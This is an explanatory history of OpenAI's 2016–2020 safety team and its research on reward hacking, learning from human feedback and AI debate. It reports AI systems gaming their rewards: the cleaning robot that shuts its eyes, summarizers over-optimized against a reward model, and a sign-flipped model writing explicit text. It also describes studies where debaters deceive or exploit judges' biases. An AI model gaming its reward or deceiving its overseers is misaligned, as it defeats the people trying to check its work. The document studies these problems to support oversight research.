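# OpenAI's safety team under Dario Amodei, 2016–2020, and the departures that formed Anthropic

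## Who was in the team and what it set out to do

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and it added a for-profit arm with capped returns in 2019 (Tech Brew, *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman*, 2020). From 2016 to 2020 a group of its researchers worked on AI safety, by which they mostly meant getting AI systems to do what people want. Dario Amodei, a physicist by training who came from Google, was the group's first leader. At the end of 2020 he and some colleagues left and founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors.

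In July 2017 Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that OpenAI had about 55 staff and that its safety team so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. Many of their colleagues already thought in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Amodei said most supported safety research but disagreed widely about how much of it anyone could usefully do so early.

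### How a reward goes wrong

OpenAI's research in those years centred on reinforcement learning, which means training a system by trial and error to earn as much numerical reward as it can. At each step t, the system receives an observation, such as a camera image, and responds with an action, such as moving an arm. It also receives a reward rₜ. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Training gradually adjusts the policy to maximise the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. These adjustments depend only on the reward, so training does not push the policy towards anything the designer wanted but left out of the reward.

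Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate the problem. If its designer rewards it for not seeing any messes, the robot can close its eyes instead of cleaning. As a made-up example, suppose there are ten messes, the robot can clear one per step, and its reward at each step is minus the number of messes in view. Without discounting, a robot that cleans gets −9, then −8, and so on up to 0, for a total of −45, while a robot with its eyes shut gets 0 at every step. Shutting its eyes therefore earns the robot more than cleaning does, and a better training algorithm is more likely to find that strategy.

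Amodei and colleagues called this reward hacking, and they doubted that designers could fix it case by case. A robot penalized for closing its eyes could still cover the mess. Capping the reward doesn't help either, because a robot with its eyes closed never needs an unusually high score. They used the same robot to illustrate four other problems. It might knock over a vase because going through it is quicker, try a wet mop on an electrical socket while learning, or carry habits from the office into a factory where they are dangerous. The remaining problem, scalable oversight, had the most influence on the team's next work. The designer wants something like the judgement of a user who has spent a few hours inspecting the office, but nobody can provide that for every training example. One suggestion was to train a model to predict the user's judgement and use its predictions as the reward.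 Christiano, Amodei and others tried a version of this a year later.

The paper avoided stories about superintelligent machines on the grounds that they led to speculation without much precision. Amodei took the same approach at OpenAI. He told Wiblin that an AGI could have the same kind of fault as a weak agent playing a video game. He disagreed with people who saw catastrophe as the default outcome, and thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer. He still thought safety research was worth doing, for the same reason that it is worth installing a fire alarm.

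### The people and their dates

The OpenAI team barely existed when *Concrete Problems*, sometimes treated as its founding document, came out in June 2016. The paper lists Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Christiano at UC Berkeley, and only John Schulman at OpenAI. Amodei joined OpenAI around July 2016. Christiano followed after finishing a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 (Filan, 2021) and stayed until 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that now controls the company.

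By the spring of 2019, OpenAI had a real safety department. In *Safety at OpenAI*, slides from a talk that April, Geoffrey Irving (2019) divided the laboratory's work into capability, safety and policy, and safety into four subteams. He summed up the goal of safety as AI systems that reliably do what humans want, "even if we understood all the consequences". The last clause rules out results that people approve of only because they have missed something.

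The Reflection subteam tried to learn what people want by asking them questions, and it produced the work on human comparisons and on debate between AI systems. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) named Christiano as team lead, but in *Why I joined AISI*, Irving lists leading the Reflection team among his past jobs. Both can be true, since Irving had left by 2020. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) puts his time at OpenAI at two years, and the journalist Karen Hao dates his arrival at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to October 2019, which suggests he joined OpenAI around the autumn of 2017. He may have been the third recruit Amodei was expecting that summer, though Amodei gave no name.

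Olah, who had moved over from Google Brain, led the interpretability work, called Clarity. Interpretability means looking inside a trained network to find out how it reaches its answers. As an example of what this can reveal, Irving's slides describe an image classifier that gave a higher probability to "pole dancing" for a picture of a punching bag because a woman was standing next to it. The plan was to inspect networks first, and later to train the bad reasoning away or remove it surgically.

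A third subteam, Robustness, worked on failures that can happen even when the reward is right, such as disasters during training or bad behaviour on unusual inputs. Foresight studied how neural networks improve as they grow, partly to help judge whether and when AGI might arrive.

Jack Clark's policy group was separate from the safety department. Irving described its job as building trust between AI laboratories and between governments, avoiding races, and holding OpenAI to commitments such as its Charter, the company's published statement of principles. The group also worked on the question of what to do with an AGI once somebody has built one. In practice, the boundary between policy and safety was loose. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Dario's sister Daniela Amodei led both from May to December 2020.

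Jan Leike was not a member of this team, though he often appears on lists of it. The mistake is understandable, since his name is second on the team's best-known early paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). But that paper gives his affiliation as DeepMind, as does *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, November 2018). He joined OpenAI in early 2021, after four years at DeepMind, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). Amodei's departure had become public on 29 December 2020, so the two overlapped little if at all. Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic, which probably added to the confusion about the order of events.

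Amodei's job changed over his four and a half years at OpenAI. According to his LinkedIn profile, he led the safety team from 2016 to 2018 and then served as research director. In 2019 he asked for a promotion to vice president of research, and in November Altman wrote to the board that he had agreed, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima in 2026. Amodei still held that title when he left.

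### Safety researchers and the largest language model

Amodei's work changed along with his title. From 2018 he helped direct OpenAI's work on language models, networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and could often perform a new task given a few examples in its input.

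Several people from the safety side worked on GPT-3. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Amodei "designed and led the research". Tom Brown, the paper's first author, had also co-written the 2017 paper on human preferences. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who consulted for OpenAI, and Sam McCandlish, who led a team on the science of scaling, used scaling laws to help decide how large to make the model and how much data to train it on. Scaling means making models more capable by using more computation, more data and larger networks. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to smaller models, that predict how much a larger one will improve. Clark led the analysis of ethical impacts.

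Amodei's reasons for joining OpenAI partly explain why people worried about AI built the most powerful language model of its day. In 2017 he told Wiblin that he had joined because OpenAI was a good place to think about safety alongside ongoing AI research. He wanted practical problems with quick feedback, which required capable systems. His example was Universe, OpenAI's platform for training agents on thousands of browser games. Researchers could train an agent on one racing game, move it to another and watch how it misbehaved.

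The argument was stronger for language models. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model that could hold a meaningful conversation with people about human values, which no system playing Atari could do. Hao also reports a strategic argument from the same period, that others would build such models anyway, so OpenAI should scale as fast as possible, hold back the release, and use the lead to work on safety.

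Members of the team disagreed about a more technical underlying belief. Irving told Tom Reed of the podcast 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that he and Amodei had debated it on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that if you train a model on plenty of good behaviour and then scale it up, the good behaviour will generalise. Irving expected something like a phase change once systems pass human level, with no data from beyond that point to show how their behaviour would change. On Amodei's view, trying a safety method on a bigger model is a fair test of whether it works, but on Irving's, that test leaves out the systems that matter, those above human level.

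The research argument holds up reasonably well, but it does not justify a model as large as GPT-3. When Stiennon and colleagues trained models on human judgements of summaries, their larger model did clearly better than their smaller one, so the method gained from scale. But the larger model had 6.7 billion parameters, about a twenty-sixth of GPT-3's size. The experiment needed models bigger than GPT-2, but not the biggest model OpenAI could build. The case for building that model depends on the strategic argument.

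Critics within the AI safety community have objected to descriptions of Amodei's role such as The Decoder's, which said he was OpenAI's "head of safety" before starting Anthropic. They say a reader would take that to be his main job, when he had spent the previous two years leading the company's most important work on capabilities. Defenders reply that the description is true because he did lead safety efforts at OpenAI.

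Calling Dario Amodei the head of OpenAI's safety team is accurate for 2016 to 2018 but not for 2020, when he was vice president of research and his sister ran safety and policy. OpenAI (2020) did not use that title when it announced his departure. It thanked him for his work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and for setting the research direction with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Amodei does not use the title on his own website either, where he describes himself as vice president and mentions the same two models. He did keep working on safety after he took on these other duties. According to his biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, he also led several teams working on long-term safety, including interpretability and human preferences.

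The author lists give mixed evidence about how far the safety team moved into capabilities work. Of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*, only Amodei is among the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors. Christiano and Olah are not listed, and neither is Irving, so the safety team as a whole did not turn into a capabilities team. But four of the 2020 summarization paper's nine authors (Amodei, Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu and Daniel Ziegler) also worked on GPT-3. Absence from the GPT-3 paper does not mean that someone opposed scaling. According to Hao, Irving brought a memo to DeepMind that argued for scaling up language models.

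Foresight is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities work. OpenAI counted research on scaling as safety work because it helps forecast how AI will develop, but the company also learned from that research how to build GPT-3. Both descriptions are accurate, so arguing over the label settles little.

The more serious criticism is that the work did harm, whatever anyone called it, by giving competitors an example to follow. Hao's reporting gives this some support. After OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, researchers at Google and Meta pressed their managers for much larger models, but most of those managers did not act until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. That delay makes GPT-3 look less like the start of the race, but it also weakens the claim that somebody else was about to build the same thing anyway, which the case for scaling first relied on heavily.

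## Teaching AI systems from human comparisons

*Concrete Problems* had suggested using predicted human judgements as the reward, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues did this. They trained a separate network, called a reward model, to predict which of two pieces of behaviour a person would prefer. The policy, which is the network that chooses actions, can then be trained on the reward model's scores for thousands of hours while people look at less than 1% of what it does. This approach became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

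Researchers had trained systems from human rankings for years, but mostly on small problems where they could choose by hand what the reward should depend on. The 2017 team wanted to show that the method worked with deep neural networks on harder tasks. Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that he had considered using only simulated feedback, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that real people would make a more compelling test.

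### Backflips and Atari games

Training runs as a loop. The agent acts, and the program cuts clips of one or two seconds from its behaviour. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says they can't compare them. The program adjusts the reward model, which scores each moment of behaviour, to fit all the choices so far. Meanwhile the agent keeps training to maximise the predicted reward, which produces new clips to compare.

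The team asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. But a comparison covers a whole clip, and the agent needs a reward at every moment. To get from one to the other, the team assumed that a clip's appeal is the sum of the rewards of its moments, and that people choose between clips with this probability:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the summed rewards of the two clips. If they are 1.5 and 0.5, the formula gives 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 73%. The result depends only on the gap between the sums, so 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 73%. Chess ratings work similarly: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

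People sometimes make mistakes no matter how large the gap is, but this formula predicts almost none when it is large, so the team assumed that 10% of answers are random. The prediction in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 71%, and no prediction can go above 95%. Training then adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, though the team ran each task only once with human feedback. The team also tested a script that always chose the clip with the higher true score. With 1,400 of the script's answers, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also gave credit for the steps that usually lead to success.

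Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. Most agents improved substantially, but many fell short of agents trained on the real score. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained the same way on the real score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, but people rewarded it for getting closer to doing so.

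In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made in less than an hour. It isn't clear how anyone would write a reward for a backflip by hand. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

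The team also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that repeated the same movements in extremely long rallies. It had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. The reward model, trained only on clips of early play, had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part. The scripted judge gave all the answers in this experiment, so human error can't explain the result. The remedy was to keep asking for comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed.

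### The first language models

The team wanted to move to language because people express complicated values in words, and because its plans for harder tasks, including debate, required AI systems that could communicate with people. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Paid labelers compared four pieces of text at a time and chose the best. About 5,000 of these choices were enough to teach the model to continue a story in a happier or more vivid style.

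The model did less well at summarizing, even with 60,000 human choices to learn from. It mostly copied whole sentences, which made up 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in its summaries of news articles. Labelers still preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they liked summaries made by copying the first three sentences at least as much.

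Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers' judgments did not match what the researchers cared about. The researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check. Two researchers choosing among the same four texts agreed about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a labeler agreed about 40% of the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. The model had learned what the labelers rewarded, so high scores from those labelers could not reveal the problem.

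### Learning to summarize

Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix this a year later, again with Reddit posts. They trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and held video calls to go over disagreements. They also collected comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to check than when every answer went straight into a running experiment. This time, when choosing between two summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

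The resulting dataset has 64,832 comparisons. The reward model reads a post x and a summary y and gives a single score, r(x, y). For each comparison, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, rejected summary))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a gap in scores into a probability. This is the 2017 formula again, with one score for the whole text in place of a sum over moments. If the preferred summary scores one point higher, the model has predicted the choice with 73% probability and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order.

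The policy starts as a copy of a language model that has already learned to imitate human-written summaries. Reinforcement learning then raises its score from the reward model, minus a deduction called the KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as:

R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes summary y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have written it, and β sets the size of the penalty. The main experiments used β = 0.05. If a summary scores 2.0 and the logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) is 20, the penalty is 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 and the net reward is 1.0. A more ordinary summary with a score of 1.5 and a log-ratio of 5 gets a higher net reward, 1.25. A log-ratio of 20 means the summary has become almost 500 million times more likely, which in a summary of 40 tokens (words or parts of words)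 takes an average increase of only about 65% in the probability of each token.

The penalty encourages the policy to keep some variety in its writing. It also keeps the summaries close to the kind of text the reward model trained on, where its scores are more reliable. A bug in the 2019 experiments showed the penalty's effect on the writing. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally produce gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model, now rewarded for low ratings, learned to write only explicit text, whatever the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

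The 2020 results were much better than the 2019 ones. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. People preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries even more often, but these tended to be longer, and longer summaries can cover more. Controlling for length reduced that preference by roughly five points, to about 65%.

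The comparison with imitation is less fair than those figures suggest. Labelers spent thousands of hours giving feedback, and the team could not put the same effort into collecting high-quality summaries for a model to imitate. The experiment shows that feedback beat imitation of summaries written by Reddit users, but not that it was the best use of the labelers' time.

### When the score stops meaning anything

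The reward model was good at some fine distinctions. When the researchers swapped people's roles in a summary, so that the wrong person did what the post described, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. It was worse at judging length. The team asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Training a policy against that reward model therefore encourages longer summaries than people want.

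To see how far such errors could go, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, with penalties ranging from strong to weak, and asked people to judge the summaries. With light training, people liked the summaries more. With heavier training, they liked them less even as the predicted score kept rising, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less. This problem, called over-optimization, resembles the cleaning robot that shuts its eyes, except that the designers had learned the reward from people instead of writing it themselves.

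Quality also fell, and sooner, when the team optimised ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. The learned reward was therefore clearly better than the usual alternative, though it still failed when optimised too far. A KL penalty limits this optimisation but doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and someone has to choose its strength. The team could find the point where quality began to fall because people can judge summaries of Reddit posts, but this check isn't available for tasks that people can't judge.

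### InstructGPT, ChatGPT and after

Some members of the summarization team then began applying the method to OpenAI's products. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and wrote that they were following the 2019 and 2020 papers. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate and ranked outputs to train a reward model. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers and ranged from brainstorming to fiction. Summaries made up only about 4% of one of the main datasets.

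Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. On tasks where the answer should use only information from a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The training also made the model worse at some standard tests, including translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this decline an alignment tax, and greatly reduced it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training in predicting ordinary text. They said they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of their labelers and researchers, not to "human values" in any broader sense.

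ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it had trained the chatbot with the same methods as InstructGPT, adding conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. It also said that ChatGPT was often too wordy, which it blamed on trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive and on over-optimization, for which it cited the 2020 paper. The team had measured both problems in summaries two years earlier.

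Developers still use RLHF, but it is now a smaller part of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last updated in September 2026, treats it as one part of post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. Developers first train the model on example answers, which teaches it to respond to questions. They then use RLHF and related methods to shape its style and match other preferences that are hard to put into words, such as how warm or detailed an answer should be. A newer kind of reinforcement learning needs no model of human preferences because it rewards answers that can be checked automatically, such as solutions to mathematical problems.

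Some developers now train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, or have AI systems make some of the judgements. Anthropic still uses human choices, though. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability report published with the model, it said that it engages workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It described the aim of post-training as behaviour that fits a constitution, a document setting out the values it wants the model to have. Lambert still lists over-optimization and a bias towards length among the difficulties of using RLHF.

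### Did it help safety or speed up AI?

Some people in the AI safety community think RLHF did more for commercial AI than for safety. After its initial training, a language model only continues the text it is given, so a method that makes it answer questions helpfully also makes it easier to sell. Two months after ChatGPT came out, one critic argued in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, that its effect was comparable to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF was mostly responsible. The critic added that no other laboratory working mainly on capabilities had built its own version of RLHF, which suggested that the method would not have been developed anyway.

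Christiano replied that this greatly overstated RLHF's role in ChatGPT's success. In his view the main causes were a free chat window that anyone could use, an underlying model that had improved a lot since GPT-3, and a public that hadn't noticed the improvement. He thought OpenAI could have had nearly the same success by training the model to imitate good conversations.

The evidence is against him on that last point, though not decisively. He relied on comparisons between two OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate the outputs reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003, which was trained against a reward model. He saw only a modest difference between them, but other commenters pointed out that the models may also have differed in their data. The InstructGPT experiments were better controlled, and their labelers preferred the full method to imitation alone about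 73% of the time. That is a large gap in quality, but it doesn't show how many fewer people would have used a slightly worse chatbot.

Christiano also argued that others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important, and that having it earlier let safety researchers start sooner on harder problems. A critic answered that if RLHF was bound to happen, his work had made no difference, and if it wasn't, the work had done harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it is inevitable, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. Both points are right, but the one about timing also applies to the commercial effects. If a few years' head start was valuable for safety research, it may also have been valuable for the companies selling the models.

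The disagreement is about how large these effects were. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while his critic estimated eight to sixteen. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought it forward by a few days. Neither had a reliable way to measure this. Christiano added that holding RLHF back might have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with more sudden progress once they found out. He thought there was a stronger case that safety-minded researchers had done harm by helping to train large language models, an argument that applies more to GPT-3 than to the work on human comparisons.

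His case for the benefits of RLHF rests on its role as a first step. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. More ambitious proposals, including debate, need the same basic methods. But he conceded that he had expected those proposals to start giving interesting results sooner, with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He acknowledged that the team could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on approaches that worked better with small models.

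## Debate between AI systems as a way to check them

Learning from human comparisons works only when people can tell which of two answers is better. Few people could compare two proofs that each run to thousands of pages, and a reward model trained on their guesses would learn to favour whichever proof looked better. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training a second AI system to help the human judge by pointing out flaws in the first system's answer.

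### The rules of the game

Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a person decides which one won. Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge to pick whichever "said the most useful true thing". One system's win is the other's loss, and both train to win. They can be copies of the same network, which keeps them evenly matched. The debates take place during training, and afterwards the system can answer without a debate. Because human time is expensive, a reward model could judge most of the debates.

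In one example, a judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. Each side raises only the point it thinks will decide the matter, so they don't have to list every fact about beaches and weather. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska.

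The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, both systems do best by telling the truth and may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim is true in a particular setting.

### What a weak judge can settle

Their theoretical argument comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems take to solve. It replaces the human judge with a simple program, H, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, H can solve the problems in a class called P. If an AI system gives it a proposed solution to check, it can also settle problems in NP, such as whether a huge sudoku has a solution. Human comparisons work similarly, since people can recognise a good backflip without being able to program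 one.

Adding an opponent extends the range further. In a debate with one statement each, Alice wins on question q if she can find a statement x such that H accepts it whatever Bob replies:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y". Each extra turn adds another symbol to the front of the formula. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes everything in NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

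Counting prime numbers shows how this can work. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong. She says four from 1 to 8, which is correct, and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the upper half, Alice splits that in two, and they continue:

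| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

After four halvings, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime. She loses because 15 is 3 × 5. The judge has had to check only some additions and this one number. Doubling the range adds one more halving, so a dispute about the primes up to a trillion would take about 40 halvings.

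The result assumes that the players have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

They came up with debate while trying to understand a related proposal, amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the same year in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI system answer those, and the person combines the results. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes its copies more useful on harder questions. On five small tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, the system learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split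 up questions, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training. But a hand-written program took the person's place, so the experiment didn't test whether people can split up real questions. In debate, people have less of this work to do, because the AI systems choose which smaller question to argue about.

### The test with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested the game with a neural network as the judge, which identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two players who could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The lying player could try all nine wrong digits, and the honest player had to win against each one.

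| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar commits to a digit first | Debate, no commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The figures are the judge's accuracy in identifying the digit. Without the commitment to one answer, the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit, so it could change its claim during the game. With four pixels and the honest player moving first, the judge then did hardly better than with random pixels (51.0%). The rule against switching answers therefore accounts for much of the benefit.

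The test had no human judge and no language. The players could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. A search program chose each move by trying thousands of continuations on the judge, so the experiment did not show that training would lead AI systems to play honestly. The team also built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal one pixel. The team found it extremely difficult to lie successfully, but they played informally and reported no figures.

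### Biased judges

People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe, and Irving and colleagues worried that no counterargument would change a judge's mind. They suggested using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or training them. They acknowledged that teaching a powerful AI system to be convincing sounds dangerous, but argued that other training methods can reward deception too, while debate at least provides an opponent that gains by exposing it.

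Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people across five experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half of them started with a mistaken view of the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy did not improve. Guessing would give 50%, so even after a debate these judges would provide a poor training signal. Groups of judges with weighted votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, which supports the suggestion to use more than one judge.

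Those debaters had no instructions to exploit people's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, told AI systems to do so in debates about who was guilty in a detective story. One side used tricks such as jargon, extra length or faulty logic, while the facts of the story stayed the same. Across 369 participants, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, though no single trick had a statistically significant effect. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect in other debates could be smaller.

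Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This difference may come from the stories, because there were only four and each had a fixed speaking order. If speaking order caused it, that could be a serious problem for debate. Better evidence shows that letting an opponent reply does not fully cancel out the effect of rhetorical tricks.

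### Flaws that nobody can find

Even with an unbiased judge, debate works only if the honest debater can find the mistake. Bob always knew which half to challenge in the prime-counting game, but *Debate update*, published by Barnes and Christiano in 2020, reported that honest debaters often don't know where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano had tested debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges, and had changed the rules to deal with evasive and ambiguous answers. A dishonest debater could often still defend a wrong answer with a long argument whose faulty step neither debater could find. Both knew the answer was wrong, but the honest debater could not show the judge why. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

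They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A mathematical test can prove that it has smaller factors without finding them. To deny this, a dishonest debater can pick a number X and claim that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent who could always identify the false one could also find the factors. The honest debater can only answer that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one can say the same about the honest proof.

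Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably see through this trick, because factoring is much harder than testing for primes. In the physics debates, they saw no way to tell such arguments from honest ones, which could also be long and fail because of one bad step. They concluded that debate is trustworthy only if an argument is small enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough that a few mistakes can't make it wrong. Later theoretical work has developed both options.

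In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater writes out the whole argument, the opponent goes through it step by step, and the judge checks only the step the opponent disputes. An honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a judge has to read when the debaters have unlimited computing power. If one debater writes down the output of every gate in a circuit of about a million logic gates, the other needs 20 bits to name the gate they dispute. The judge reads those 20 bits and three more, for the gate's output and its two inputs.

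Writing everything out works only if someone can do it, and Barnes and Christiano had pointed out that experts often know things from experience that they could not turn into a step-by-step argument for a layperson.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to splitting up claims but changed Bob's job. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins. In the factoring example, Bob can give low probabilities to Alice's two claims, and she can't show that either is unreasonable because she doesn't know where the factors are.

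This protects the judge from obfuscated arguments but also rejects some correct ones. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. An argument with a hundred essential steps would do badly, even if every step were right. The main theorem originally contained an error, which a July 2026 version corrected with a new definition of stability.

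Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found simpler rules for the same class of problems. Bob either picks one of Alice's smaller claims to dispute or shows that her argument depends too much on small errors, in which case she loses. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding one of those by choosing at random. If she had said 50, a single wrong paper could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50.

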